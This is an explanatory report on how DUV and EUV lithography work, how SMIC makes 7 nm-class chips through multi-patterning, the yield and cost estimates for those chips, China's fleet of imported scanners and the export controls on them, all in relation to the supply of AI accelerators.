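# China's domestic DUV and EUV lithography and the supply of advanced AI chips

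## What do DUV and EUV lithography machines do, and why do AI chips need them?

Lithography is the step in chipmaking where a machine called a scanner uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The scanner determines the size of the smallest features a factory can print, and so how many transistors fit on a chip. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers (nm, billionths of a meter) and a layer of water between lens and wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and print much finer patterns. The Dutch company ASML makes most of the world's immersion machines and all of its commercial EUV machines.

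China has no commercial EUV machines. The United States pressed the Netherlands to block a sale in 2019, and export controls have kept the machines out since, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a 2026 study by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Chinese factories make their most advanced chips on immersion machines bought from ASML, while state-backed Chinese companies are trying to build both types domestically. Their progress affects how many AI chips China can make and how good those chips can be.

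### One layer of a chip

A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, lists the steps that make up a single layer. The factory first deposits a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material, then coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive polymer. The textbook chapter *Overview of Lithography* describes the coating step. A tool drips a little liquid resist onto the wafer and spins the wafer fast. The excess flies off and the solvent evaporates, leaving a solid film roughly 0.1 to 2 micrometers thick. A short bake makes the film denser.

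The scanner now aligns the new pattern with those already on the wafer and exposes the resist. In a DUV machine, light shines through a mask, a glass plate that carries the pattern for this one layer in opaque chromium, and a lens projects the image onto the wafer at a quarter of its size. Most errors on the mask shrink by the same factor. One exposure covers a field of at most 26 by 33 mm. The machine lights only a narrow slit of the field at a time, moving the mask and wafer simultaneously, with the mask moving four times as fast. It then steps to the next field. A wafer has the area of about 80 full-size fields. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, an immersion model, exposes 330 wafers an hour, or one every eleven seconds.

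The light changes the chemistry of the resist where it lands. In the usual "positive" type, the exposed parts become soluble and a liquid developer washes them away, leaving a stencil on the wafer. Reactive gases then etch the film underneath through the stencil's openings. For some layers, the factory also bombards the wafer with ions to tune its electrical properties. Finally, it strips off the remaining resist and begins the next layer.

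*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) likens lithography to developing a photograph, repeated dozens of times. A modern 7 nm logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to *The Lithography Loophole*, an April 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that argues for tighter export controls. Turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months. ASML says EUV machines print the most intricate layers of the most advanced chips, while DUV machines print the majority of layers. A Chinese factory with EUV would therefore still need DUV machines, including immersion models.

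### Resolution

Engineers measure the fineness of a pattern by its half-pitch. In a row of identical parallel lines, the pitch is the distance from one line to the next, and the half-pitch is half of that. A formula known as the Rayleigh criterion gives the limit for a single exposure:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. It equals the refractive index of the medium above the wafer times the sine of half the cone's angle, so in air it cannot exceed 1. The best DUV optics use water, which has a higher index, and reach an NA of 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process, such as the illumination angle, mask design and resist behavior. Its physical lower limit is 0.25, according to ASML.

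An immersion DUV machine has a resolution of 0.27 × 193 nm / 1.35, or about 39 nm. A standard EUV machine has a resolution of 0.32 × 13.5 nm / 0.33, or about 13 nm. The k1 values used here (0.27 and 0.32) are implied by ASML's specifications, which list a resolution of 38 nm for its immersion machines and 13 nm for EUV.

Immersion machines can't print much finer lines in a single exposure, because even at the physical limit of k1 they would reach only about 36 nm. To go finer, a factory has to build one layer from several exposures or extra etching steps. This practice, called multi-patterning, takes more time and spoils more chips. EUV prints much finer lines despite its much smaller aperture, because its wavelength is 14 times shorter. In a plain grid, one EUV exposure could pack almost nine times as many features into the same area. ASML has also begun to ship "High NA" EUV machines with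 an aperture of 0.55, which at the same k1 reduces the half-pitch to about 8 nm. It expects them to start supporting high-volume manufacturing in 2027.

An EUV machine makes its light from a plasma of tin. Air and glass both absorb light at this short wavelength, so the machine steers it through a vacuum with mirrors. Each mirror is built from more than 100 thin layers and polished to less than an atom's thickness. VerWey counts 100,000 parts and 5,000 suppliers for a single machine. A standard machine costs between €170 million and €200 million, and a High NA machine around €350 million, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*, a report on ASML's results for 2025.

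### Overlay, throughput, uptime and yield

A laboratory machine that prints 13 nm lines must meet four other requirements before a chipmaker will use it to produce wafers for sale.

Overlay is the error, in nanometers, with which one printed pattern lines up with another. If a contact hole misses the wire beneath it, the chip can fail even if both patterns are sharp. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, an older immersion model, holds overlay to 1.6 nm when the same machine prints both patterns and to 2.5 nm between matched machines. The second number matters a great deal in a large factory, where a wafer rarely returns to the same scanner every time. Overlay has improved slowly, with the error of ASML's best immersion machines falling from 3 nm in 2010 to 1 nm about a decade later, according to Raaijmakers in the trade magazine Bits&Chips. Van Gerven, in *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping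 into low-NA tools*, reports an overlay of 0.9 nm between machines for the current NXE:3800E, an EUV model. Multi-patterning requires tighter overlay because the separate exposures have to interlock within a single layer.

Throughput is the number of wafers a machine exposes per hour. It depends partly on how much light the resist needs, called the dose, so ASML states the dose when it gives throughput figures for its EUV machines. A machine with a weak light source can print lines accurately but still be too slow for a factory to use.

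Uptime is the share of time that a machine is fit to run, and ASML gives a figure of more than 97% for the NXT:1980Di. A machine rated at 295 wafers an hour would expose 7,080 in an unbroken day, while ASML's *DUV lithography systems* puts the demonstrated daily output of its latest immersion machines at more than 6,000. Early EUV machines worked but were far less productive. Factories began to adopt EUV in 2013 and took until 2017 to expose their first million wafers, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*. One modern immersion machine exposing 6,000 wafers a day would reach a million in less than six months. On the older EUV machines, a single mirror defect could stop production for 48 hours, until a modular design cut the repair time to between eight and ten hours.

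Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. The scanner is only one influence on it, but small losses multiply over many steps. If each of 80 lithography steps independently ruined 1% of the chips, only about 45% would survive. A given number of defects lowers yield more when the chips are large, because a speck that ruins one of a thousand small chips may ruin one of a few dozen large ones.

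ASML's figures for two machines on sale today put the types side by side. The half-pitches follow from the formula above.

| | Immersion DUV (NXT:1980Fi) | EUV (NXE:3800E) |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 193 nm | 13.5 nm |
| Numerical aperture | 1.35 | 0.33 |
| Optics | Lenses, with water above the wafer | Mirrors in a vacuum |
| Smallest half-pitch, one exposure | about 39 nm | about 13 nm |
| Overlay between machines | 2.5 nm | 0.9 nm |
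| Wafers per hour | 330 | 220 |

The immersion machine is faster per exposure. That advantage disappears on any layer that needs two or more immersion exposures where EUV needs one.

### Why a 7 nm chip has nothing 7 nm wide

A node is the trade name for a generation of chip process, such as 7 nm or 5 nm. The names once matched a real dimension on the chip, but a smaller number now means little more than a denser chip than the previous generation's. For example, Environmental Expert's *Model TWINSCAN NXE*, a catalog listing for an earlier EUV machine, gives a resolution of 13 nm but recommends the machine for the 5 nm and 3 nm nodes. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* has the same wavelength and aperture, and the company sells it for 2 nm chips.

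Two companies' 7 nm processes can therefore differ in density, speed and yield. A node also isn't tied to one type of machine. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, the Foundation for American Innovation (2025), another think tank, said that the same immersion machines can make both 28 nm chips, which count as mature technology, and 7 nm chips, which are under American export controls. A seller can't tell from a machine's model alone which chips the buyer will make with it.

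### What is inside an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a packaged product for training or running AI models. It contains one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and beside them stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data quickly. A die is one piece of patterned silicon cut from a wafer. The HBM stacks consist of DRAM, the type of memory chip that computers use for data they are working on. Packaging mounts the dies on a common base and wires them together. The American Enterprise Institute treats logic, memory and packaging as three separate bottlenecks for China, and considers logic the hardest to replicate. HBM supply is also a serious limit, and lithography matters there too because the leading memory makers now print a growing number of DRAM layers with EUV.

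Finer transistors help an accelerator in two ways. First, more of them fit in the same area. If a new process halves the space each transistor takes up, the same wafer carries twice as many, and the designer can use them for more units that multiply and add. This density is even more valuable because a scanner cannot print a die larger than 26 by 33 mm in one exposure. At that limit, a designer who wants more transistors has to shrink them or join several dies.

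The second is energy. Each time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges a tiny capacitance, which takes energy proportional to that capacitance and to the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors and shorter wires have less capacitance, so the chip can do more calculations per watt. This matters a lot in a data center, where thousands of accelerators share a fixed supply of power.

AI chips don't strictly need EUV. VerWey wrote in 2024 that all of the most advanced AI chips contained dies made with EUV, but the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which had no EUV machines, had already sold 7 nm chips in 2022. A country restricted to coarser processes can compensate by making more dies, linking more accelerators together and using more electricity. How much it can compensate depends on how many wafers its scanners can expose and how many of the resulting dies work.

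### Who makes the machines and who uses them

SMIC, founded in 2000, is China's leading foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Its main customer for advanced chips is Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, which designs the Ascend AI accelerators. CXMT, founded in 2016, is a Chinese maker of DRAM. Foundries are usually compared with TSMC of Taiwan, which started 7 nm production in 2018 and now makes 2 nm chips. TSMC is also much larger than SMIC, with revenue of $122 billion in 2025 compared with SMIC's $8 billion in 2024, according to the AI Futures Project.

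ASML sells all of the world's EUV machines. *Financial performance*, part of ASML's annual report, reports that the company sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, up from 44 the year before, and 279 DUV machines, down from 374. The DUV totals include both immersion machines and "dry" machines, which have no water layer and print coarser patterns. Of the 374 DUV machines sold in 2024, 129 were immersion machines.

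Nikon of Japan is ASML's only commercial rival in immersion lithography, and sources disagree about Nikon's market share. The AI Futures Project gives ASML 98.7% and Nikon 1.3%, citing 2024 data from the research firm TechInsights, but does not say whether these are shares of machines or revenue. The American Enterprise Institute gives ASML 90% of shipments and names no year. Nikon's uneven sales probably explain most of the gap. Van Gerven (2025), in *Nikon aims to challenge ASML's dominance in ArF immersion*, reports that Nikon sold 11 immersion machines in the year to March 2024 and none in the following nine months. Nikon put the world market at just under 100 machines a year, so selling 11 would leave ASML with roughly 90%. In calendar 2024, when Nikon sold nothing after March, a 1.3% share would be about two machines against ASML's 129. Even in its better year, Nikon sold too few machines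 to replace ASML as a supplier to a country that buys dozens of them.

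## How are 7 nm and 5 nm chips made without EUV, and at what cost?

An immersion machine can print parallel lines with a pitch of about 78 nm in one exposure. The finest wires have a pitch of 36 to 40 nm in a 7 nm chip and 28 to 32 nm in a 5 nm chip, according to *EUV lithography weighing the options for future logic and memory applications*, an article from the Belgian research institute imec. Chinese factories make these finer wires with multi-patterning, and they lose the most chips to it when the dies are large, as in AI accelerators.

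### From 80 nm to 20 nm

The simplest method is to expose the layer twice. The factory splits the pattern between two masks, each carrying every other line. It exposes and etches the first set of lines, coats the wafer with fresh resist, then exposes and etches the second set in the gaps. Engineers call this litho-etch-litho-etch, or LELE. In theory, it reduces a pitch of 80 nm to 40 nm. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Lithography Choices*, a 2016 trade-magazine survey, puts the practical reduction at 30%, which would give 56 nm. A third round reduces the pitch further, but it requires another mask and another pass through the scanner.

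Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) draws all the lines with one exposure and leaves the rest to deposition and etching. Starting from a pitch of 80 nm, it could go like this:

1. The scanner prints the lines, and the factory etches them into a sacrificial film. Each line, called a mandrel, is 30 nm wide, with a gap of 50 nm to the next.
2. A deposition tool coats everything, including the sides of the mandrels, with an even film 10 nm thick.
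3. An etch that works straight down removes this film from the flat surfaces. It survives only on the sides of the mandrels, as two thin upright walls called spacers.
4. Another etch removes the mandrels. The spacers remain, 10 nm wide and 40 nm apart from center to center.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the cycle, using the spacers as the new mandrels. Another 10 nm film leaves a wall on each side of every line, and the pitch falls to 20 nm. One exposure has then produced four times as many lines as the mask contained. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) inferred this process from the fins in SMIC's newest chips. Fins are the thin ridges of silicon through which a transistor's current flows. SMIC appears to print mandrels at a pitch of 128 nm, which an immersion machine can do easily,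 and to finish with fins at a pitch of 32 nm.

SADP and SAQP produce long parallel lines, joined at the ends where the spacers wrapped around each mandrel. A circuit needs separate wires that stop in particular places, so the factory exposes the layer again with a "cut" or "block" mask, which marks where to break the lines. The cuts can sit as close together as the lines, so one immersion exposure often can't print them all and the factory has to split them between two or more masks. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Why EUV Is So Difficult*, also from 2016, Uday Mitra of the equipment maker Applied Materials said that cutting the lines was harder than making them. These methods also give designers less freedom, because they favor straight wires that all run in one direction.

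### Why overlay matters more

In LELE, the second set of lines has to land midway between the lines of the first. Suppose the lines are 20 nm wide with 20 nm gaps. If the second exposure is off by 2.5 nm, the overlay error between matched NXT:1980Di machines, the gaps alternate between 17.5 and 22.5 nm. Lines can short-circuit across narrow gaps, and uneven gaps make the chip's timing less predictable.

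Alignment errors also accumulate. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so two exposures that each align to an earlier layer with an error of 2.5 nm are misaligned with each other by about 3.5 nm. If four exposures each align to the one before, the last can be misaligned with the starting layer by 5 nm.

SADP avoids this problem for the lines because the spacers form directly against the mandrels, but the spacing then depends on the mandrels' width. If the mandrels in the example are 32 nm wide rather than 30 nm, the spacers end up alternately 42 and 38 nm apart, which is called pitch walking. SAQP carries this error into a second round of spacers. Overlay still matters for the cuts, because each cut must remove all of one line without damaging its neighbors. Each edge of the cut can be off by 10 nm when the lines and gaps are 20 nm wide, but by only 5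 nm when they are 10 nm wide. That allowance has to cover overlay, pitch walking and errors in the size of the cut.

Multi-patterning requires less resolution from a scanner but more accuracy and speed. *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes* (de Graaf, Weichselbaum et al., 2016) describes how ASML improved the alignment sensor and raised throughput from 250 to 275 wafers an hour, because its customers needed more exposures per wafer. AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV* reported that ASML later added the NXT:2000i for factories with even tighter overlay requirements at the same nodes. A scanner with good resolution but mediocre overlay could still make 28 nm chips, where one exposure per layer is enough, but it would struggle at 7 nm.

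### How many exposures a wafer needs

The most widely repeated figures come from ASML, which said in 2016 that a 7 nm chip takes 34 lithography steps with immersion and multi-patterning, compared with nine with EUV. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* still used these figures in 2026. They can only cover the finest layers, since a whole chip takes far more than nine steps. They also come from the company that sells the EUV machines and predate volume production at 7 nm.

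In Semiconductor Engineering the same year, managers at Samsung and ASML estimated how many masks a whole chip would need. Samsung's Kelvin Low expected 80 to 85 at 7 nm without EUV, up from 60 at 14 nm. ASML's Michael Lercel thought EUV would bring the total down to the 60s or even the 50s. That is consistent with replacing 34 exposures with nine, which would cut Low's total by 25, to between 55 and 60.

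They also cast doubt on the American Enterprise Institute's estimate that Chinese factories use 1.5 to 2 times as many immersion scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. The institute starts from more than 80 lithography steps and then doubles or quadruples about a dozen critical layers, but by Low's count the 80 steps already include multi-patterning. Even if they did not, the extra exposures would add only 15% to 45%, less than the 50% to 100% the estimate implies.

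Suppose a chip takes 82 exposures without EUV, 34 of them on the finest layers. EUV would replace those 34 and leave the other 48 unchanged. If immersion machines do all 48, a factory without EUV needs 82 immersion exposures instead of 48, or 1.7 times as many. If dry machines do half of the 48, it needs 58 instead of 24, or 2.4 times as many. The difference in total scanner time is smaller because a factory with EUV also spends time on its EUV machines. At the rated speeds of current machines, the factory without EUV needs only about 1.3 times as many scanner hours. The immersion ratios matter more for China because immersion machines are its scarce resource.

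At 5 nm the penalty should be larger, because more layers have features too fine for double patterning. A translated Korean press report on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, says that DUV needs at least four exposures where EUV needs one or two. If a 5 nm process had 15 EUV layers, for example, replacing each with four immersion exposures would add 60 to the 48 above, making the total about 2.3 times the number of immersion exposures in a factory with EUV. *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the complete mask set for SMIC's own process and so provides an actual count, but TechInsights, the Canadian teardown company that produced it, sells it to subscribers.

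Counting only scanner hours also misses much of the cost. Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) adds few exposures but many rounds of deposition, etching and measurement, which need their own machines. Each mask layer takes a factory 1 to 1.5 days, according to Semiconductor Engineering, so a 7 nm wafer spends nearly five months in production. Lercel said EUV would save at least a month.

### Yield and the size of the die

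A simple model shows how much more defects hurt AI chips than phone chips. If defects fall on the wafer at random, and any one of them ruins a die, then

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

At 0.2 defects per square centimeter, a 1 cm² phone chip yields 82%, while a 6.5 cm² AI die made in the same factory yields 27%. Doubling the defect density would cut those yields to 67% and 7%. Real defects tend to cluster, so more dies work than the formula predicts, but large dies still have lower yields than small ones.

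Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm², according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to improve yield, because TSMC reportedly made many of the larger ones, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. At 0.2 defects per square centimeter, the smaller die raises the yield from 26% to 45%. However, each accelerator contains 40% less logic silicon.

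An AI die consists largely of identical cores, so the manufacturer can switch off a faulty one and sell the chip at a lower specification. At the same defect density, a 6.5 cm² die has a 27% chance of no defects and a 35% chance of exactly one. If cores take up 80% of the area and the chip still works with one switched off, the share of dies fit for sale rises from 27% to about 56%. Huawei sells its Kirin 9030 phone chip in two versions with different core counts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. That would let it use dies with a faulty core, though it might offer the second version only to reach a lower price.

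A yield figure means little without the die size and the criteria for counting a die as good, and most published figures for SMIC include neither.

### What teardowns found inside SMIC's chips

SMIC has not published a roadmap for its advanced processes, so the best evidence comes from companies that buy Huawei phones, cut up the chips and measure them. SMIC's first 7 nm process, N+1, reached the market in 2022. Its successor, N+2, appeared in late 2023 in the Kirin 9000s phone chip. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified a third process, N+3, in the Kirin 9030, the chip in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max.

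Measurements of N+3 don't support the 5 nm label that news reports often give it. TechInsights found it denser than N+2 but much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner compared N+3 with TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV, but they warn that they measured only a handful of cross-sections.

| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | 30–32 nm | 34 nm |
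| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard logic cell | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of the lowest wiring layer | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Patterning of that layer | SAQP | double patterning |
| Million transistors per mm² | 113.4 | 107.7 |

SMIC has therefore matched a process that used EUV, but with more difficult patterning. Its lowest wires need SAQP, while TSMC's need only double patterning, and cross-sections show that the trenches for SMIC's lowest wires taper more than those in the layers above. SMIC also saved area through design, for example by placing the contact to a transistor's gate directly on top of the transistor instead of beside it. Gate pitch and cell height each fell 9.5% from N+2, which implies about 22% more transistors in the same area.

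The density hasn't brought comparable efficiency. Huawei's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. The gap reflects both Apple's better core design and its newer TSMC process, so it overstates the effect of lithography alone. For AI chips, Epoch AI compares N+3 with the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. That process fits about 224 million transistors per mm², twice as many as N+3. Epoch expects Huawei to use N+3 for the Ascend 950 and 960.

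SMIC may not remain China's only manufacturer of these chips. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the foundry group Hua Hong on the government's orders.

### Where the yield and cost figures come from

The American Enterprise Institute wrote in April 2026 that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. Its source is a March 2025 article on the hardware site TechPowerUp, which quotes an online tipster's summary of a report by Kiwoom Securities, a Korean broker. The summary gives the same cost difference and puts SMIC's yield at "roughly one-third".

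Nearly the same numbers had appeared a year earlier, in February 2024, when the Financial Times (as reproduced by Today in the Markets) reported that SMIC was charging 40–50% more than TSMC for its 5 nm and 7 nm products. Its sources were three people close to Chinese chip companies. The newspaper also put SMIC's yield at less than a third of TSMC's, and Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* interpreted this as the yield at 7 nm. The price difference for two nodes seems to have been reported later as a production cost difference for one of them. None of these figures can describe N+3 in production, since the first N+3 chip reached the market in late 2025.

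The 20% figure is harder to trace. SemiWiki's Korean report puts TSMC's 5 nm yield above 90%, and a third of that is 30%. Enki AI's *SMIC's AI Chip Strategy 2026*, a vendor's web page, gives a range of 20% to 40%, but for the Ascend 910C, a 7 nm chip. If the figure came from there, the institute has applied the lowest yield for a large 7 nm die to a different process.

Price and yield together suggest a much larger cost disadvantage than 40–50%. Foundries commonly sell whole wafers, so the customer pays for the bad dies. If Huawei paid 1.4 to 1.5 times TSMC's price for a wafer with a third as many good chips, each good chip would cost it 4.2 to 4.5 times as much. The chip engineers in Asia Times similarly said in February 2024 that 5 nm chips made with DUV could cost several times as much as those made with EUV. They guessed that SMIC's yields were 50% at 7 nm and 30–40% at 5 nm.

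Later yield estimates are no firmer. Morgan Stanley projected that SMIC's yield on AI chips would be 30% at the end of 2025, according to a press report copied into *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a discussion on a defense forum. A July 2025 rumor put SMIC's 5 nm yield at 60–70%, but Wccftech's *SMIC 5nm yields between 60 and 70 percent claims tipster* reported it with open disbelief. A January 2026 article copied into the forum thread says SMIC must reach a yield of at least 50% on N+3 for the Ascend 950 to succeed, which suggests that the yield was still below 50%.

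The yield estimates may differ partly because they refer to different dies. A 30% yield on a 665 mm² die implies 0.18 defects per square centimeter. At that density, a phone chip the size of the Kirin 9030, about 140 mm², would yield 78%, and one of the Ascend 950's 400 mm² dies would yield 48%. If the rumored 60–70% yield was for a phone chip of that size, the same process would yield 23–36% on the Ascend die. Most of these reports are compatible with a yield of roughly 25% to 50% for fully working Ascend 950 dies, but nobody outside the companies has measured it.

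SMIC's accounts give only indirect evidence of what its advanced chips cost to make. In the last quarter of 2025 its average price per wafer rose by $37 and its cost per wafer by $56, and the investment analysts at Dolphin Research said low yield at the 7 nm class was reducing margins. Profits then recovered, and the state newspaper Global Times reported $479 million for the second quarter of 2026 (*Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%*, 2026). It reported that third-quarter profits were 123% higher than a year earlier, on record revenue of $3.19 billion (Ma, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, 2026). However, most of SMIC's business is in older processes, and its co-chief executive credited products such as controllers and specialty memory for the results. The results show that SMIC can afford an inefficient advanced line,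 but not how inefficient that line is.

### How far the method can go

For a company that can buy EUV machines, multi-patterning becomes more expensive than EUV fairly early. Mark Phillips of Intel said in 2016 that an EUV exposure was worth its cost only if it replaced at least three immersion masks and the associated process steps. TSMC still planned to make its first 7 nm chips without EUV and to introduce it at 5 nm.

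SMIC has to judge whether a finer process would improve on its own previous one. Ahmad and Wagner describe a possible N+4 process with 137.8 million transistors per mm², about the same as TSMC's 5 nm process and 22% more than N+3. It would probably require quadruple instead of double patterning on at least one more wiring layer. On a 400 mm² die, an increase from 0.2 to 0.25 defects per square centimeter would lower the yield from 45% to 37% and cancel the whole gain in working transistors per wafer. The wafer would also cost more. SMIC might go ahead anyway, because a denser chip can use less power and a package can hold only a limited amount of silicon.

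Ahmad and Wagner describe a successor to N+4, called N+5, with 163.6 million transistors per square millimetre, which would need power wiring on the back of the wafer. They expect shrinking beyond N+5 to become increasingly unattractive. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at or below the density of a 5 nm process until at least the end of the decade. Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice president, told Asia Times that 5 nm was possible with existing DUV machines but would be very expensive.

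Others think multipatterning can go further. In *Exploring Grid-Assisted Multipatterning Scenarios for 10A-14A Nodes*, Fred Chen examines processes of the 1 to 1.4 nm class and argues that finer patterns don't require far more masks. In one of his schemes, adding a mask with a diagonal grid halves the number of cut masks, which reduces the total number of masks. He concedes that such schemes need more complex etching or restrict where designers can place wires. His argument is about whether the patterns are feasible, so it doesn't establish what yield a factory would get. In 2016, Mitra similarly said that the individual capabilities for octuple patterning existed but that pitch walking and cuts would be difficult.

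Huawei's LogicFolding technique stacks transistors instead of shrinking them. It splits a block of logic between two dies and bonds them face to face, which shortens the wires and fits more transistors in the same footprint. The first phone chip to use it, the Kirin 9050 Pro, came out in September 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026). Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip with LogicFolding in 2030. Stacking avoids finer patterning but doesn't save scanner time, because each die still needs its full set of exposures and a chip with two layers of logic uses about twice the wafer area of a flat chip with the same footprint.

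## How many foreign machines does China have, and what may it still buy?

Chinese factories probably have about 350 immersion machines, nearly all from ASML. They can still buy more, but only from an older family, the NXT:1980i, and not for factories that make advanced chips. The total is an estimate because the published counts cover different machines and years.

### Counting the fleet

The largest published number is 1,400, which Shen Bo, ASML's president for China, gave in a 2023 interview reported by TechPowerUp. It covers all the DUV lithography and metrology machines that ASML had installed in China by then. Metrology machines only measure wafers, and many of the lithography machines are dry models. The same interview led to reports that ASML would have 500 to 600 DUV machines in China by early 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by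 2025 (Updated)* (2023), ASML called this a mistranslation. The company was aiming to be able to build 600 a year for the whole world.

Import figures exclude metrology equipment. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, reports that China imported 93 lithography machines from the Netherlands in 2021, 78 in 2022 and 176 in 2023. These 347 machines again include dry models and any machines bound for foreign-owned factories in China.

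The American Enterprise Institute estimated the number of immersion machines for 2024 alone. ASML sold 129 worldwide that year, and the institute assumed that 70% went to China, which gives about 90. The same percentage appears in a 2025 investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, a bipartisan panel of the US Congress that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The committee obtained sales data from the five leading makers of chipmaking equipment, including ASML. It calculated China's share of the machines that ASML sold each year:

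| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry machines | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

The 2024 column agrees with ASML's annual report. ASML sold 374 DUV machines that year, of which 129 were immersion and 245 were dry. The committee's shares imply that China bought 90 immersion and 157 dry machines. The total of 247 is 59% of the 418 lithography machines ASML sold, which matches the committee's overall figure. ASML supplied both sets of numbers, so the match isn't independent confirmation, but it shows that the 70% figure for immersion is a share of machines, not revenue. China's share of ASML's revenue was 36%, because ASML's other customers also buy the costlier EUV machines.

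The AI Futures Project writes that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. It probably means immersion machines, since imports of all types had reached almost twice that number by the end of 2023. Nikon estimated the worldwide market at roughly 100 immersion machines per year. At that rate, the committee's percentages imply about 26 for China in 2022 and 45 in 2023. Adding the 90 from 2024 makes about 160, and another 20 in 2021 would bring the total to 180.

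A rough estimate of the whole fleet must also include the years before and after. China imported 97 Dutch lithography machines in 2019 and 2020. If the immersion share was the same as in 2024, about 35 of them were immersion machines. In 2025 China spent about 9% less on ASML machines than in 2024, which suggests about 80 more. That would put the fleet at almost 300 at the end of 2025. Deliveries of 40 to 80 machines in 2026 would raise it to between 335 and 375. These totals don't include machines bought before 2019 or the few that Nikon sold, and they don't subtract any that have been retired, so the true number could easily be 50 higher or lower.

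### Export rules since 2019

The 2019 block on EUV left immersion machines available for several more years, and the rules on them arrived in stages.

The United States introduced broad controls on chipmaking equipment in October 2022. They apply to the production of logic chips at 16/14 nm and below, and of advanced memory. The controls now ban the sale to anyone in China of more than three dozen types of equipment that are useful only for making such chips. The House committee calls equipment that can also make older chips "node-agnostic", and the rules ban its sale only to particular companies and factories. The rules also forbid Americans to support advanced Chinese factories without a license, even by servicing machines already installed there.

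The United States needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation because companies in those countries make the scanners. The three governments reportedly reached an informal agreement in January 2023. In June the Netherlands announced that ASML would need a license to export its better immersion machines, the NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. TrendForce reported that Chinese companies knew licenses would be difficult to get starting in January 2024 and bought heavily before then. According to Evertiq, an electronics trade publication, they imported 16 Dutch lithography machines worth $763 million in one month, ten times the value of a year earlier.

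In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to a less advanced model, the NXT:1980Di, according to *How the latest US chip export controls exposed China's weak link* (Che and Cao). The House committee says the controls required a license only for sales to certain advanced factories, such as SMIC South, where SMIC has its 7 nm lines. Other Chinese factories could buy the machine freely.

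On September 7, 2024, the Dutch government began requiring its own license to export the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Evertiq's *China ‘dissatisfied’ with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools* reports that this brought Dutch rules into line with the American restrictions of 2023. The main effect, according to Bits&Chips' *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules*, was that ASML now applies to The Hague for permission, whereas only Washington had restricted these models before. In November 2025 the European Union added immersion machines to its common control list, which extended the license requirement to exports from every member state. ASML (2025) said this changed nothing for the company because it already needed a Dutch license.

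The American rule of December 2024 went further by claiming authority over equipment made abroad with American technology, but it exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch government therefore still decided on most ASML exports. The rule also restricted software that could adapt DUV machines for multi-patterning, according to the American Enterprise Institute. In the same month, the US government added three more chip companies with links to Huawei to its Entity List, which names organizations that need a license to receive American technology.

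Together these rules divide ASML's machines into four groups:

| Machines | Restriction | Who in China can buy them |
|---|---|---|
| EUV, all models | Dutch block since 2019 | Nobody |
| NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i | Dutch license since 2023 | In practice nobody: orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero in 2024 |
| NXT:1970i and 1980i | US license for advanced factories since 2023, Dutch license since September 2024 | Factories that don't make advanced chips (ASML has retired the 1970i) |
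| Dry DUV | No countrywide ban | Most factories |

The NXT:1980i family includes the 1980Di and the faster 1980Fi. Newer immersion machines mainly offer tighter overlay and higher speed, so restricting them makes 7 nm production less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

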